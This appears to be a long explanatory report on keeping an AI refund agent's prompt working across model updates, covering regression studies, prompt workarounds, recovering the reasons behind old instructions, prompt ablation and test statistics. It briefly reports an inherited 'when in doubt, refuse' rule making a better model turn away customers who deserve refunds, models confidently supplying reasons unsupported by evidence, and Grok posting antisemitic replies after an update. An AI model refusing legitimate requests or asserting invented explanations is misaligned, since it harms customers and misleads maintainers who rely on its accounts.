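*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) was the first well-known measurement, and compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct code from running unedited.

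They also criticised a test that asked whether numbers were prime. Every number tested in the paper's first version was prime, and GPT-4 had gone from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no. That looked like a collapse in ability, although neither version of the model seemed to be working out the answer. The criticism is right about ability, but a maintainer whose program runs the model's code still has a broken program.

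Ma, Yang and Kästner identified three obstacles to regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken: the provider controls the updates, small differences in a prompt's wording alter the results, and the same input can give different answers on different runs.

To deal with the last obstacle, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the change in its success rate was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to check for false alarms, this rule flagged nothing.

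On 300 instruction-following prompts, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points. Scores got reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts but reliably worse on 8.3%, or about 25 prompts, a decline that a maintainer who looked only at the average would have missed. These shares are probably higher than they would be for a routine agent, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often right only some of the time.

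Formatting also mattered between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. A change in format may not matter if a person reads the refund agent's replies, but it can stop a payment if another program reads them to trigger it.

Skipping a version may reduce the disruption. Results changed reliably on 19.7% of the instruction-following prompts in the first move and 20.0% in the second, but on only 24.0% in a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, because some of the changes cancelled out. On the mathematics questions, the direct move changed fewer answers than either single step. This is only one sequence of models, but it is evidence against the assumption that skipping an upgrade only postpones the disruption.

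The same model update can help one prompt and hurt another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. Both prompts had the model grade, on a four-point scale, how well a passage answers a search query. One asked for the grade directly, and the other derived it from the model's scores on a set of questions. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the direct prompt's agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, while the other's rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A maintainer therefore can't rely on another team's good experience with the same upgrade.

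A model update is more likely to break behaviour that the prompt never mentions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that each stated only some of a task's requirements, then tested them on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, compliance with unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. The refund agent may always have been polite to angry customers without being told to, so its maintainer wouldn't think to test for that.

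### A company's migration

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts from Tursio, which sells a search tool for company databases, passed every test on GPT-4-32k but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 missed some requirements that users had left unstated, such as putting results in date order when the question was about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the company's program could not read.

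The team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This shows that migration is possible, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team revised the prompts until the tests passed. The old model's score of 100% also came partly from fitting the prompts to that model. Tursio's engineers had a large test suite and knew what their prompts were for, but they still had to build another set of 110 questions for future migrations, and checking those questions took manual work.

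Even a 2% failure rate would mean ten more mistakes a day for a refund agent that handles 500 messages daily.

Studies that move prompts between entirely different models give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and reduced it in 16. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one failed on all five other models tested. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using another model's tuned system prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. So most prompts probably survive a migration more or less intact, but it is hard to tell in advance which will not. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that works across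 tasks.

### Workarounds and entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) gives a general explanation of why replacing one part can disrupt a whole system. A machine learning model combines all its inputs to produce a result, so changing one input can alter how much the others count. The paper calls this entanglement and summarises it as "changing anything changes everything".

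They also described what happens when developers build a correction on top of a model's errors. Suppose the old model approves many refunds that it should refuse. A developer adds "when in doubt, refuse" to the prompt, and the errors roughly balance. A new model could judge these cases correctly without help, but the instruction is still there, so the agent gets worse with the better model and refuses customers who deserve a refund.

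*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), based on 20 interviews and a survey, reports that teams building software-engineering agents saw their systems improve or deteriorate after a provider's update, even though the teams had changed nothing themselves. One participant said that safeguards written for a weaker model had "turned into shackles" on a stronger one. The study recommends separating the lasting parts of a system from those that only make up for a model's current weaknesses, and 67.9% of survey respondents rated this practice effective.

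An experiment in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) illustrates the effect with school arithmetic problems. One prompt told the model to use only the information given and no common sense. This stopped GPT-4o from making mistakes such as allowing twice for party guests who don't turn up. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with these rules, 93 with a simple request to think step by step, and 88 with no instructions. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% both with the rules and with no instructions, and 96.4% with the simple request.

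That evidence is only suggestive. The experiment ran each problem once, and the lead on GPT-4o comes from four problems. The identifier given for GPT-5 is also dated October 2024, ten months before the date in OpenAI's name for the released model, so it is unclear which model the experiment used.

A maintainer can keep useful rules and remove obsolete workarounds only if they can tell which is which. The wording of the line banning Friday refunds doesn't show which it is. The line may have a business reason, or its author may have added it because the old model miscounted days across a weekend and kept approving returns after the deadline. If it is a workaround, it should go as soon as a new model can count the days correctly, but a better model doesn't change whether the shop needs a business rule.

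Ordinary programs contain workarounds too, such as code that avoids a bug in an old web browser. A programmer can often look up which version fixed the bug, but model providers don't publish a comparable list of every mistake a new version no longer makes. A test can show that the new model counts days correctly without the Friday line, but not that the line was added to fix day counting.

### Whether better models need shorter prompts

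A more optimistic view is that newer models understand plain instructions better, so maintainers can delete most of the old workarounds, leaving less to maintain. Results from Yang and colleagues partly support this. When they left out requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, models still met 65.2% of them almost perfectly. A method that chose which requirements to state produced prompts with 43% fewer tokens and better results.

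The same study also shows the risk of deleting an instruction because the model already behaves that way. The behaviour then depends on the model's defaults, which are the part most likely to change in the next update. The prompt gets shorter, but the maintainer still has to check the requirement after every migration, now without a written reminder of it.

An old prompt can also cause problems when a new model follows it more literally. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, warns that the model follows existing instructions more closely and is less likely to infer unstated rules. An author who wrote "never discuss delivery" to discourage long explanations may have relied on the old model to ignore the instruction when a customer's parcel was missing. A model that follows it would leave the customer without an answer.

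Better models help most with general good practice, such as clear formatting, which a model can learn from its training, and least with facts specific to one business, such as a shop's rule about Friday orders.

### Freezing an open-weight model

A company can avoid forced migrations by running an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider can then withdraw or silently update the model, and the maintainer can choose when to upgrade. This may be enough for a narrow task that rarely changes.

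Keeping an old model works only if the company controls the copy. Microsoft's retirement policy also covers the models it hosts from other companies. Training a closed model further doesn't protect it either, since OpenAI shuts down customised versions along with the base model. Some customers can arrange private access after a shutdown. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term, but customers generally can't use those models.

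Freezing also leaves several problems unsolved:

- Refund laws, products and customers' habits keep changing, so the prompt will still need edits.
- Newly discovered ways of tricking the model will keep working on it until someone adds a defence.
- Somebody has to maintain the machines and the software that runs the model, and that person may leave too.
- Identical weights don't guarantee identical answers. Xu and Wu cite research that traces some of the variation to numerical rounding and to how a model routes work internally.

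Freezing the model preserves a way to investigate the reason for the Friday line, although it doesn't recover the reason itself. If the line corrected a fault in the old model, the clearest evidence is how that model behaves without it, which nobody can test once the provider switches the model off. The refund agent's maintainer therefore has 90 days to run the old model with and without the line and save the results.

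## Recovering reasons from text, version history and people

Running the old model with and without the Friday line can show what the line does, but not what its author was worried about. Maintainers of old code look for reasons in its text, its version history and the memories of people who worked on it. An agent's maintainer can search the same places, with mixed results.

### Design recovery and concept assignment

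*Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* (Chikofsky and Cross, 1990) set out the standard definitions. Reverse engineering means identifying a system's parts and how they relate, and describing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction, without changing it. Design recovery also draws on "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning", according to the definition quoted in the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*. Listing the tools the refund agent can call is plain reverse engineering. Looking up the shop's promotions calendar to explain the Friday line is design recovery, because nothing in the agent mentions promotions.

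Reasons recovered this way are partly guesses. A University of Washington course slide warns that recovered designs may not be the original ones, "even if there were any explicit ones".

*The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) explains why maintainers have to guess. It compares the statement that a program "reserves an airline seat" with code that checks that a requested seat is available and then calls a function to reserve it. The statement depends on knowledge of the world that is missing from the code, which contains only variables and operations on them. The concept assignment problem is to discover the human concepts behind a program and match them to the code that implements them.

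A tool can recognise some concepts, such as sorting, from code alone, because a sorting routine has much the same structure whatever it sorts. But a program's operations on data are not enough to establish that it reserves airline seats, because similar code could reserve theatre tickets. Programmers therefore collect clues until they are confident enough about what the code is for.

In an example from Biggerstaff and colleagues, a programmer finds an unfamiliar block of variables with names like "brkpts" and "brkat". The variables probably belong together, because their names are similar and blank lines separate them from the rest of the code. Someone who knows debuggers can also guess that the variables track breakpoints, the places where a debugger pauses a program so that a programmer can inspect it. To set a breakpoint, a debugger saves the original instruction at that place, puts an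 interrupt there, and later restores the original. If the guess is right, the code should contain a table of saved instructions, a table of their locations, and functions that use both. Finding these makes the guess much more likely to be right.

A prompt instruction such as "No refunds on orders placed on a Friday" is already in human terms. Biggerstaff and colleagues argued that people need both a human description and a formal one to make any but the most trivial changes to a program. Maintainers of old code have the formal description and must reconstruct the human one, whereas a prompt's maintainer has the human description but can't read the computation that the model performs with it.

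Either description can leave out the reason. A programmer may work out that some code reserves airline seats and still not know why it never assigns row 13. Someone maintaining a prompt gets to that question sooner, but will find it just as hard to answer.

### Names, comments and wording

Biggerstaff and colleagues observed that people starting on a large unfamiliar program read the names and comments first. These are good clues to what code is about, but they seldom explain why someone changed it. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for reasons in the written material attached to 63 changes in five popular Java projects. Only three of the 68 sets of code comments contained any reasons.

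Instructions for agents seem to do better. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in which 26% of directives to agents gave a reason. This figure and the earlier one measure different things, but prompt authors have an extra incentive to explain their instructions because the model reads the explanation too. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes advice that Claude will often ignore a document if the instruction file only gives its location. The author has to "pitch the agent on why and when to read the file", and a later maintainer can read that explanation too.

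The wording can also mislead. Like the outdated commands that Xu and Wu studied, the Friday line may only record how things were when someone wrote it, such as what customer-care staff were doing that month.

### Line histories and commit messages

If the prompt is under version control, a maintainer can trace a rule back to the commit that introduced it:

1. Find the commit that last changed the line.
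2. Look at the version just before that commit. If the rule was already there in other words, repeat the search from that version.
3. At the commit that introduced the rule, read the message and everything else that changed with it.

The second step matters for prompts because developers often rephrase them, so the last person to touch the Friday line may only have tidied its grammar. Tafreshipour and colleagues also found that developers often split a prompt into pieces of text in the code and join them when the program runs, so a maintainer may have to trace several files. If the author edited the prompt on a provider's website, there may be no version history.

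Commit messages rarely explain why a prompt was changed. Of the 931 that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined, 204 mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 142 were general, such as "Tweak prompts", and 62 (6.7% of all 931) were specific. Even the specific messages don't always include a reason, because the researchers counted a message as specific if it described the change, its purpose, or both. For example, "Add explanation of when to use SUM vs. COUNT" describes the edit, but a later maintainer still has to guess what went wrong without it.

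Three of the 62 specific messages were about adapting to a change in technology, for example "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo". Such messages are very useful when a model is about to change, because they identify likely workarounds, but only about one commit in 300 had one.

These figures may understate how much the records explain. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to pick out the 204 messages, and it may have missed some. A message can also explain a prompt change without mentioning it. The same model classified 59.7% of the commits that changed prompts as feature development. If the commit that introduced the Friday line had the message "Launch Friday flash sale", the change would count as undocumented, even though the message would tell the maintainer why the line was added.

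### Issue reports and discussions

When a commit message is no help, programmers look for the issue report or pull request behind it. Sun and colleagues measured how much these sources add. They distinguished a change's goal (what the developers wanted to achieve) from its need (why the change was necessary). Of the 63 commit messages, 60 gave the goal but only ten gave the need. Including issue reports, pull requests, reviews and comments raised the number of changes with a recorded need to 34.

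Following the links more than tripled the number of changes with a known reason, but 29 still had none. Only nine changes had records of the alternatives that developers had considered.

One of the changes was to OkHttp, a library that programs use to communicate with web servers. The commit message was about dropping support for ALPN, a way for a program and a server to agree on a protocol. A comment in the code and two issue reports showed that the change was needed because a bug in Android 4.4 could crash the program. One report also recorded workarounds the developers had considered. The Friday line could similarly have been added to protect against a fault in someone else's software. A maintainer who discovers such a reason can check whether it still applies, which for OkHttp would mean finding out whether any users still have Android 4.4.

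Sun and colleagues spent about 83 hours searching for the reasons behind the 63 changes, or 79 minutes per change. A maintainer would be quicker, since the researchers labelled every sentence, but issue threads are long, and even in the threads that contained reasons, only about a fifth of the sentences expressed them.

Ordinary projects would probably have worse results, because Sun and colleagues chose well-known projects and left out commits that bundled unrelated changes. But they didn't search chats, mailing lists or meeting records, which may hold some of the missing reasons.

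For instruction files, the chance of finding related material depends on the format. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of updates to CLAUDE.md files came in the same pull request as code changes, which a maintainer can read. But 52.5% of updates to AGENTS.md files had neither an accompanying code change nor a recent agent failure. For the refund agent, the closest thing to an issue report is a customer complaint or an email from the finance department. Nothing links these to the prompt, so the maintainer has to search for them by date.

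### Asking people

Calling the author takes less effort than any of this, but the wording of the questions matters. A leading question such as "Was it because of the Friday sales?" invites the author to agree. An open one such as "What was going on when you added this?" might produce a detail the maintainer can check, such as a month or the name of a colleague who complained.

Interviews may work better for prompts than for code, because a maintainer can read the Friday line aloud to someone in finance who has never seen a program and ask whether it sounds familiar. The person who asked for a business rule is often not the one who typed it, and may still work at the shop.

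### Language models as readers of old records

A language model can read years of commits, tickets and emails far faster than a person. Researchers have tried models on COBOL programs, which are some of the hardest legacy code. Banks and insurers still use COBOL, a decades-old business language. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) notes that years of changes made without the original developers can obscure what the code was for. It uses two cooperating agents to explain functions, files and whole projects, partly because many COBOL programs are too long for a model to read at once. *CoSTAR* (2026) trains models to summarise a COBOL program one section at a time, using constraints from the data definitions, which COBOL keeps in a separate part of the program.

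These methods aim to recover what the code does in business terms, and they can get even that wrong. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model can write a fluent summary that completely misinterprets the business logic, often with no documentation to check it against. It proposes combining several measures of confidence, because no single one is adequate. That may catch misreadings of the code, since the summary can be compared with the code itself, but it is less likely to catch a false reason if the true one isn't in the code.

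The broader literature is similarly mixed. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability*, Matias, Freire and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that models helped people understand code but also made false statements about it.

Sun and colleagues directly tested whether models can recover the reasons for software changes. Their system, Argus, collects the material linked to a change, has a model pick out the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, and then has it summarise each. On 50 test changes, Argus found 91.1% of the sentences that expressed a need, but only 39.2% of the sentences it labelled as needs actually expressed one. In 9 of 33 cases, it supplied a need where the researchers had found none. Those 9 were more than a third of the 25 changes with no recorded need.

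Argus's most common mistake was to give a nearby problem as the motive for a change. One change only removed an unnecessary package, but someone in a linked discussion had complained that debug mode was not recording certain events, and Argus gave that complaint as the reason. This kind of mistake is harder to catch than pure invention, because a maintainer who checks the source will find a real complaint.

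More capable models did worse. With the same prompt, GPT-o4-mini wrongly labelled 79 sentences as needs, GPT-5.2 labelled 123, and Gemini 3 Flash labelled 221. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models read too much into the context. The gap was also partly due to the prompt, which had been developed for GPT-o4-mini. Tailoring it to each model cut GPT-5.2's errors to 86, but Gemini's only to 184. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these numbers are a poor guide to current error rates. But given these results, a maintainer can't assume that a better model will be more likely to answer that nobody recorded a reason.

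Twelve programmers who tried Argus's summaries found them useful. But they were unfamiliar with the changes, so they would have had difficulty noticing if a summary gave a false reason for one.

The closest evidence for prompts is the generation experiment by Shanto and colleagues. Of 278 passages the model generated, 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent, 61.2% partly preserved it, and none contradicted the original. The model was given only a list of 16 topics, the project's programming language and popularity, a short summary of the project, and three example files from other projects.

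"Intent" in this experiment means the content of an instruction, such as which tests to run. The model was therefore reconstructing what developers had written, which should be easier than working out why they had written it.

More worryingly, the model included a section on ownership or contacts in 97% of its files, although it is hard to tell from a short summary who owns a project. The topic was on the list, so the model wrote something under it. A model asked why the Friday line exists may likewise give a reason even if it has no evidence.

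This danger is greater with prompts because almost any explanation fits them. The debugger explanation of "brkpts" would have failed if the code had contained no table of saved instructions. But the Friday line would look the same whether its author was worried about late payments, final sales, fraud or a shortage of weekend staff. Plausibility is therefore very weak evidence that a reason is correct, and the maintainer has to check the reason against something outside the prompt.

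### Checking a proposed reason

Dates provide the simplest check. A maintainer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for several possible reasons, each with a quotation from a dated document, and tell it that "no recorded reason" is an acceptable answer.
2. Open each document and confirm the quotation and the date.
3. Reject any reason that depends on something that happened after the line first appeared.
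4. For each remaining reason, decide what other record should exist if it is true, and look for it.
5. Look for a record that fits one reason and conflicts with the others.

People are likely to skip the last step. If the shop would have sent an email about Friday promotions anyway, finding that email doesn't favour the promotions explanation over any other, even though it feels like confirmation.

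A reason that fails the third step can't be why the author added the line, but it may still be a good reason to keep the line.

### Logs and saved conversations

Agents can leave a kind of record that older software didn't. If the author drafted the prompt with a language model's help, the saved conversation may contain the request, the bad answer that led to it, and the versions the author rejected. Commit messages usually lack these needs and alternatives.

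Logs can also stand in for a missing version history. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code inserts the text of CLAUDE.md into a message directly after the system prompt, and Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md into a message. Logs of complete messages therefore contain dated copies of the instructions. If the refund agent's logs include its system prompt, the maintainer can search them for the first day the Friday line appears.

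When an agent wrote the instruction itself, the log records what a person asked for and the text the model was given. Suppose a manager wrote "stop giving money back on these" beneath three complaints, and the agent turned that into a general ban on refunds. The manager's reason is in the complaints, but the model made the rule broader than the request. If no person was involved, the log may show only a failure followed by an edit, which is decent evidence of what triggered the rule but not that the rule was a sensible response.

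The agent's own explanation, if it gave one, needs more caution, because it is more text from the same model and may not describe what actually led the model to write the line. Asking the model again later is worse. Without the saved conversation, its answer can only be a guess from the prompt, like any other reader's. An explanation saved at the time is still worth having. In Chakrabarti's experiment, prompts hardly grew when the model recorded its reasons and could read them later.

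Teams could make such records routine by requiring anyone who adds an instruction, human or agent, to include the reason and a link to the conversation that led to it. Zarzycki found that 52.7% of repositories with agent instructions had rules about the instruction files themselves, and teams could add this requirement to those rules. The company would also have to keep the conversation after its owner leaves.

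### The history of the Friday line

Suppose the shop has unusually good records. The maintainer traces the Friday line to a commit from Tuesday 9 September 2025, about a month before the author left. The commit message is "Tweak refund rules", and there is no linked ticket.

The maintainer gives a language model the shop's tickets, calendars and finance emails, and it proposes three possible reasons: Friday payments clear late, Friday promotions were final sale, or the agent miscounted days across weekends and approved late returns. Finance records rule out the first as the original reason, because the payment delays only began in November, when the shop changed its payment provider. The delays might still justify keeping the line.

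The day before the commit, someone in customer care opened a ticket about a Friday order that the agent "should not have refunded". The customer had placed the order on Friday 8 August, during a final-sale promotion, and asked for a refund on Monday 8 September. The shop's 30-day return period had ended that Sunday. The refund was wrong both because the order was final sale and because the request was late, but the ticket doesn't mention either reason.

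A saved conversation shows that the author pasted the ticket into a chat with a language model and asked for a line to "stop these Friday refunds". The model wrote the current line. This explains why the ban covers every Friday order, but not which mistake the author had in mind. On the phone, the author remembers only some trouble with Friday refunds. The person who opened the ticket has also left.

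The line could still be a business rule, meant to enforce the final-sale terms, or a workaround, meant to stop the agent from approving late returns. A 30-day period that starts on a Friday always ends on a Sunday, so an agent that miscounted weekends could easily get Friday orders wrong. The commit, the ticket, the conversation and the author's memory fit both explanations, so the maintainer needs to find out whether the old model miscounts the days.

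## Recovering requirements by testing behaviour

The provider has not yet withdrawn the old model, so the maintainer can test whether it miscounts the days. Programmers who inherit undocumented code also experiment on it when they can't find an answer in the records. Four of their techniques can be used on agents, but each needs changes because an agent's answers vary.

### Four techniques on ordinary code

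Michael Feathers proposed a way to add tests to legacy code that has none. His characterisation tests record what a program does now, whether or not anyone wanted it. For an old function that calculates delivery charges, a programmer would work like this:

1. Write a test that gives the function some input, such as a parcel weighing 0 kg, and expects an obviously wrong answer, such as −£1.
2. Run the test. It fails, and the failure message gives the function's real answer, £4.99.
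3. Change the test to expect £4.99, so that it passes.
4. Repeat with other inputs, especially ones that the planned change might affect.

From then on, the test fails whenever an edit changes the charge for an empty parcel. The charge is probably a bug, but an invoicing program may rely on it. Feathers therefore advises programmers to mark suspicious behaviour and raise it with someone.

Recorded-output comparison applies the same idea to a whole program. The programmer saves a batch of real inputs, such as one day's orders, runs the old program on them, and saves the outputs. After each change, they run the new program on the same inputs and compare the two sets of outputs line by line. They must explain every difference except expected ones, such as the time of the run.

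Specification mining looks for general rules instead of single answers. A tool records the function calls and values in thousands of runs, then lists patterns that always held, such as "no refund is larger than the payment". It drops patterns that occurred only a few times, and a programmer reviews the rest, some of which will be coincidences. For example, if every recorded order was in pounds, the tool may list that as a rule.

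Delta debugging finds which parts of an input cause a result. Its basic algorithm, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) explains, takes a list and a property, and returns a shorter list that still has the property. Suppose an eight-line file crashes a program, and the cause is lines 3 and 6 together:

1. Try each half of the file alone. Neither crashes the program, because each contains only one of the two lines.
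2. Cut the file into quarters and try each alone. None of them crashes the program either.
3. Leave out one quarter at a time. The program still crashes without lines 1 and 2, so discard them. Lines 7 and 8 go in the same way.
4. Leave out single lines from what remains. Lines 4 and 5 go, and lines 3 and 6 stay.

Removing either remaining line would stop the crash. With a longer file, there might be an even shorter version that still causes the crash but can be reached only by removing several lines at once.

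Delta debugging can also be applied to a prompt, by removing instructions and checking that the agent still handles certain cases correctly. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies it to the short descriptions that help an agent choose among its stored skills, and keeps only the clauses the agent needs to choose correctly.

### When the answers vary

All of these techniques assume that the same input gives the same output. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although each run started with the software reset to the same state.

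In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on a much larger scale, with 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. Each agent went through the tasks ten times, and its overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on every one of five attempts. A maintainer who ran each case once would record many successes that the agent couldn't reliably repeat.

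Delta debugging is especially fragile here, because one lucky run can make it discard a line that the agent needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* deals with this by repeating each successful test. If the second result differs, the algorithm marks the shortened prompt "unresolved" instead of counting it as a success.

Agents can also give many acceptable answers. Two polite refusals may share hardly any words, so a line-by-line comparison would report a difference that doesn't matter to customers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to methods that instead check properties and relations that should hold across runs. For the refund agent, one such property is that it never pays back more than the customer spent, and a useful relation is that changing the customer's name should not change the decision.

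*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a looser version of recorded-output comparison. The tester saves a good run, then checks that a new run calls the same tools in the same order, gives an answer with a similar meaning, and uses at most 20% more tokens. These checks are easy to automate, but they can fail acceptable runs and pass bad ones. An agent that reads the returns policy before the customer's order, rather than after, would fail for no good reason. "We can refund this order" and "We can't refund this order" may count as similar because they share most of their words.

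Another way to get repeatable tests is to replace the model with stored replies, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) proposes. This works well for checking the surrounding code, but it can't show what the Friday line does, because no model reads the prompt during the test.

### A procedure for agents

Combining these ideas gives a procedure that the refund agent's maintainer could follow:

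1. Sample logged conversations at random, then deliberately add rare and borderline cases.
2. Replay each case in a test copy of the shop's systems, and record both the reply and every tool call.
3. Write scoring rules that accept any good answer.
4. Run the unchanged agent several times on each case to see how much it varies on its own.
5. Remove one instruction, rerun the same cases, and compare the results. Then put the instruction back and try the next one.
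6. Remove pairs of instructions that may affect each other.
7. Show the differences to someone who knows what the shop wants.

The test copy in step 2 must reproduce the date of the request as well as the customer's order. Otherwise, a customer who asked for a refund on day 10 would look months late, and the agent would correctly refuse it. Step 5 is prompt ablation.

Many teams would get stuck on the second step. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun prompts from 101 projects whose commit messages documented a prompt change, and succeeded with only seven. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that used a language model. Their prompts also contained placeholders that the program filled from user input, databases or outside services, so the researchers often couldn't reconstruct the full text.

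In four of the seven projects, the change worked as intended. In two it had no visible effect, although one of those changes added worked examples to the prompt. In the last, it changed the model's answer in a way the developer had not intended. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits work, since four out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%. The finding that 94 projects could not be tested is more informative. A company that logs complete messages is better placed to run such tests, because its logs contain prompts with the gaps already filled.

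### Scoring rules and automated judges

A simple program can score the most important part of the refund agent's work, because the tool calls show whether it issued a refund, for how much, and for which order. For written answers, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a stored set of questions with facts chosen by experts. The scoring program checks that an answer includes the required values, contradicts none of them, and covers every mandatory point. For example, when the refund agent refuses a request, its answer might have to state the correct deadline.

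It is harder to write a rule for whether a refusal is kind, so teams often ask a language model to judge. The judge makes mistakes of its own. If *p* is the true share of good answers, *a* the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *b* the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes, the pass rate it reports is:

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 90%, the reported rate falls from 86.5% to 83%. The five-point drop appears as only 3.5 points, which makes it harder to notice.

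Those mistakes only make the comparison less precise, but a judge with a consistent bias can reverse the result. If the judge gives long replies higher scores, removing an instruction to be brief will look like an improvement even if customers dislike the longer replies. A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may also miss the same mistakes.

People can check a judge by labelling some answers themselves. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers will contain only about ten bad ones, which is too few to estimate how many bad answers the judge passes, so the maintainer should add known failures. Ge and colleagues' AgentAuditor also gives the judge cases that people have already labelled and that are similar to the one being judged, but the evidence for it covers only yes-or-no judgements of safety and security in English.

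The judge also needs maintenance, because it is a prompt run on a model that the provider may withdraw. Yu and colleagues found that a grading prompt's grades can match people's much less often after a change of model. A maintainer who changes the agent's model and the judge's model together can't tell which one changed the score.

### How many cases

Suppose the refund agent now handles 95% of cases correctly, and the maintainer wants to know whether removing an instruction lowers that to 90%. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is:

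*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.90, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 140 cases per version, but detecting a fall to 94% would take more than 8,000. With the imperfect judge described above, detecting the fall to 90% would take about 1,650 cases.

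These have to be different cases, because running 43 cases ten times each also gives 430 results but describes only 43 customers. Repeated runs measure how dependable the agent is on each case, but covering more of what customers ask requires a larger sample.

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If removing the instruction breaks 6% of cases and fixes 1%, the net drop is still five points, but about 220 cases are enough because the maintainer can compare the versions case by case. Repeating the runs also guards against chance results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 in a single run, partly because it was 0.300 ahead on one task. The lead later shrank to 0.0035, which was indistinguishable from zero.

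*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third is useful because without it, a team with 50 test cases tends to treat finding no difference as proof that there is none. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Simple agents cost far less to test. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78%.

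An agent can also pass all 300 runs and still fail in use. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 1%. The maintainer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 500 messages a day would make about five mistakes daily.

Rare conditions are the biggest danger when removing an old instruction. Suppose the Friday line matters in only one conversation in 2,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 logs contains no such conversation is (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. The test would probably show no harm from deleting the line, even though the shop would meet the condition about 90 times a year. A 95% chance of including at least one example would require about 6,000 random logs. It is much more efficient to search the logs for Friday orders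 and to write test cases for situations the logs may not contain, such as a promotion the shop no longer runs.

### What ablation has found

In July 2025, xAI used prompt ablation to trace a fault in its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted antisemitic replies on the social network X after an update, live for 16 hours, brought back a set of old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the team ran multiple ablations and traced the behaviour to three lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The team had an advantage over the refund agent's maintainer because it knew which behaviour it was trying to trace.

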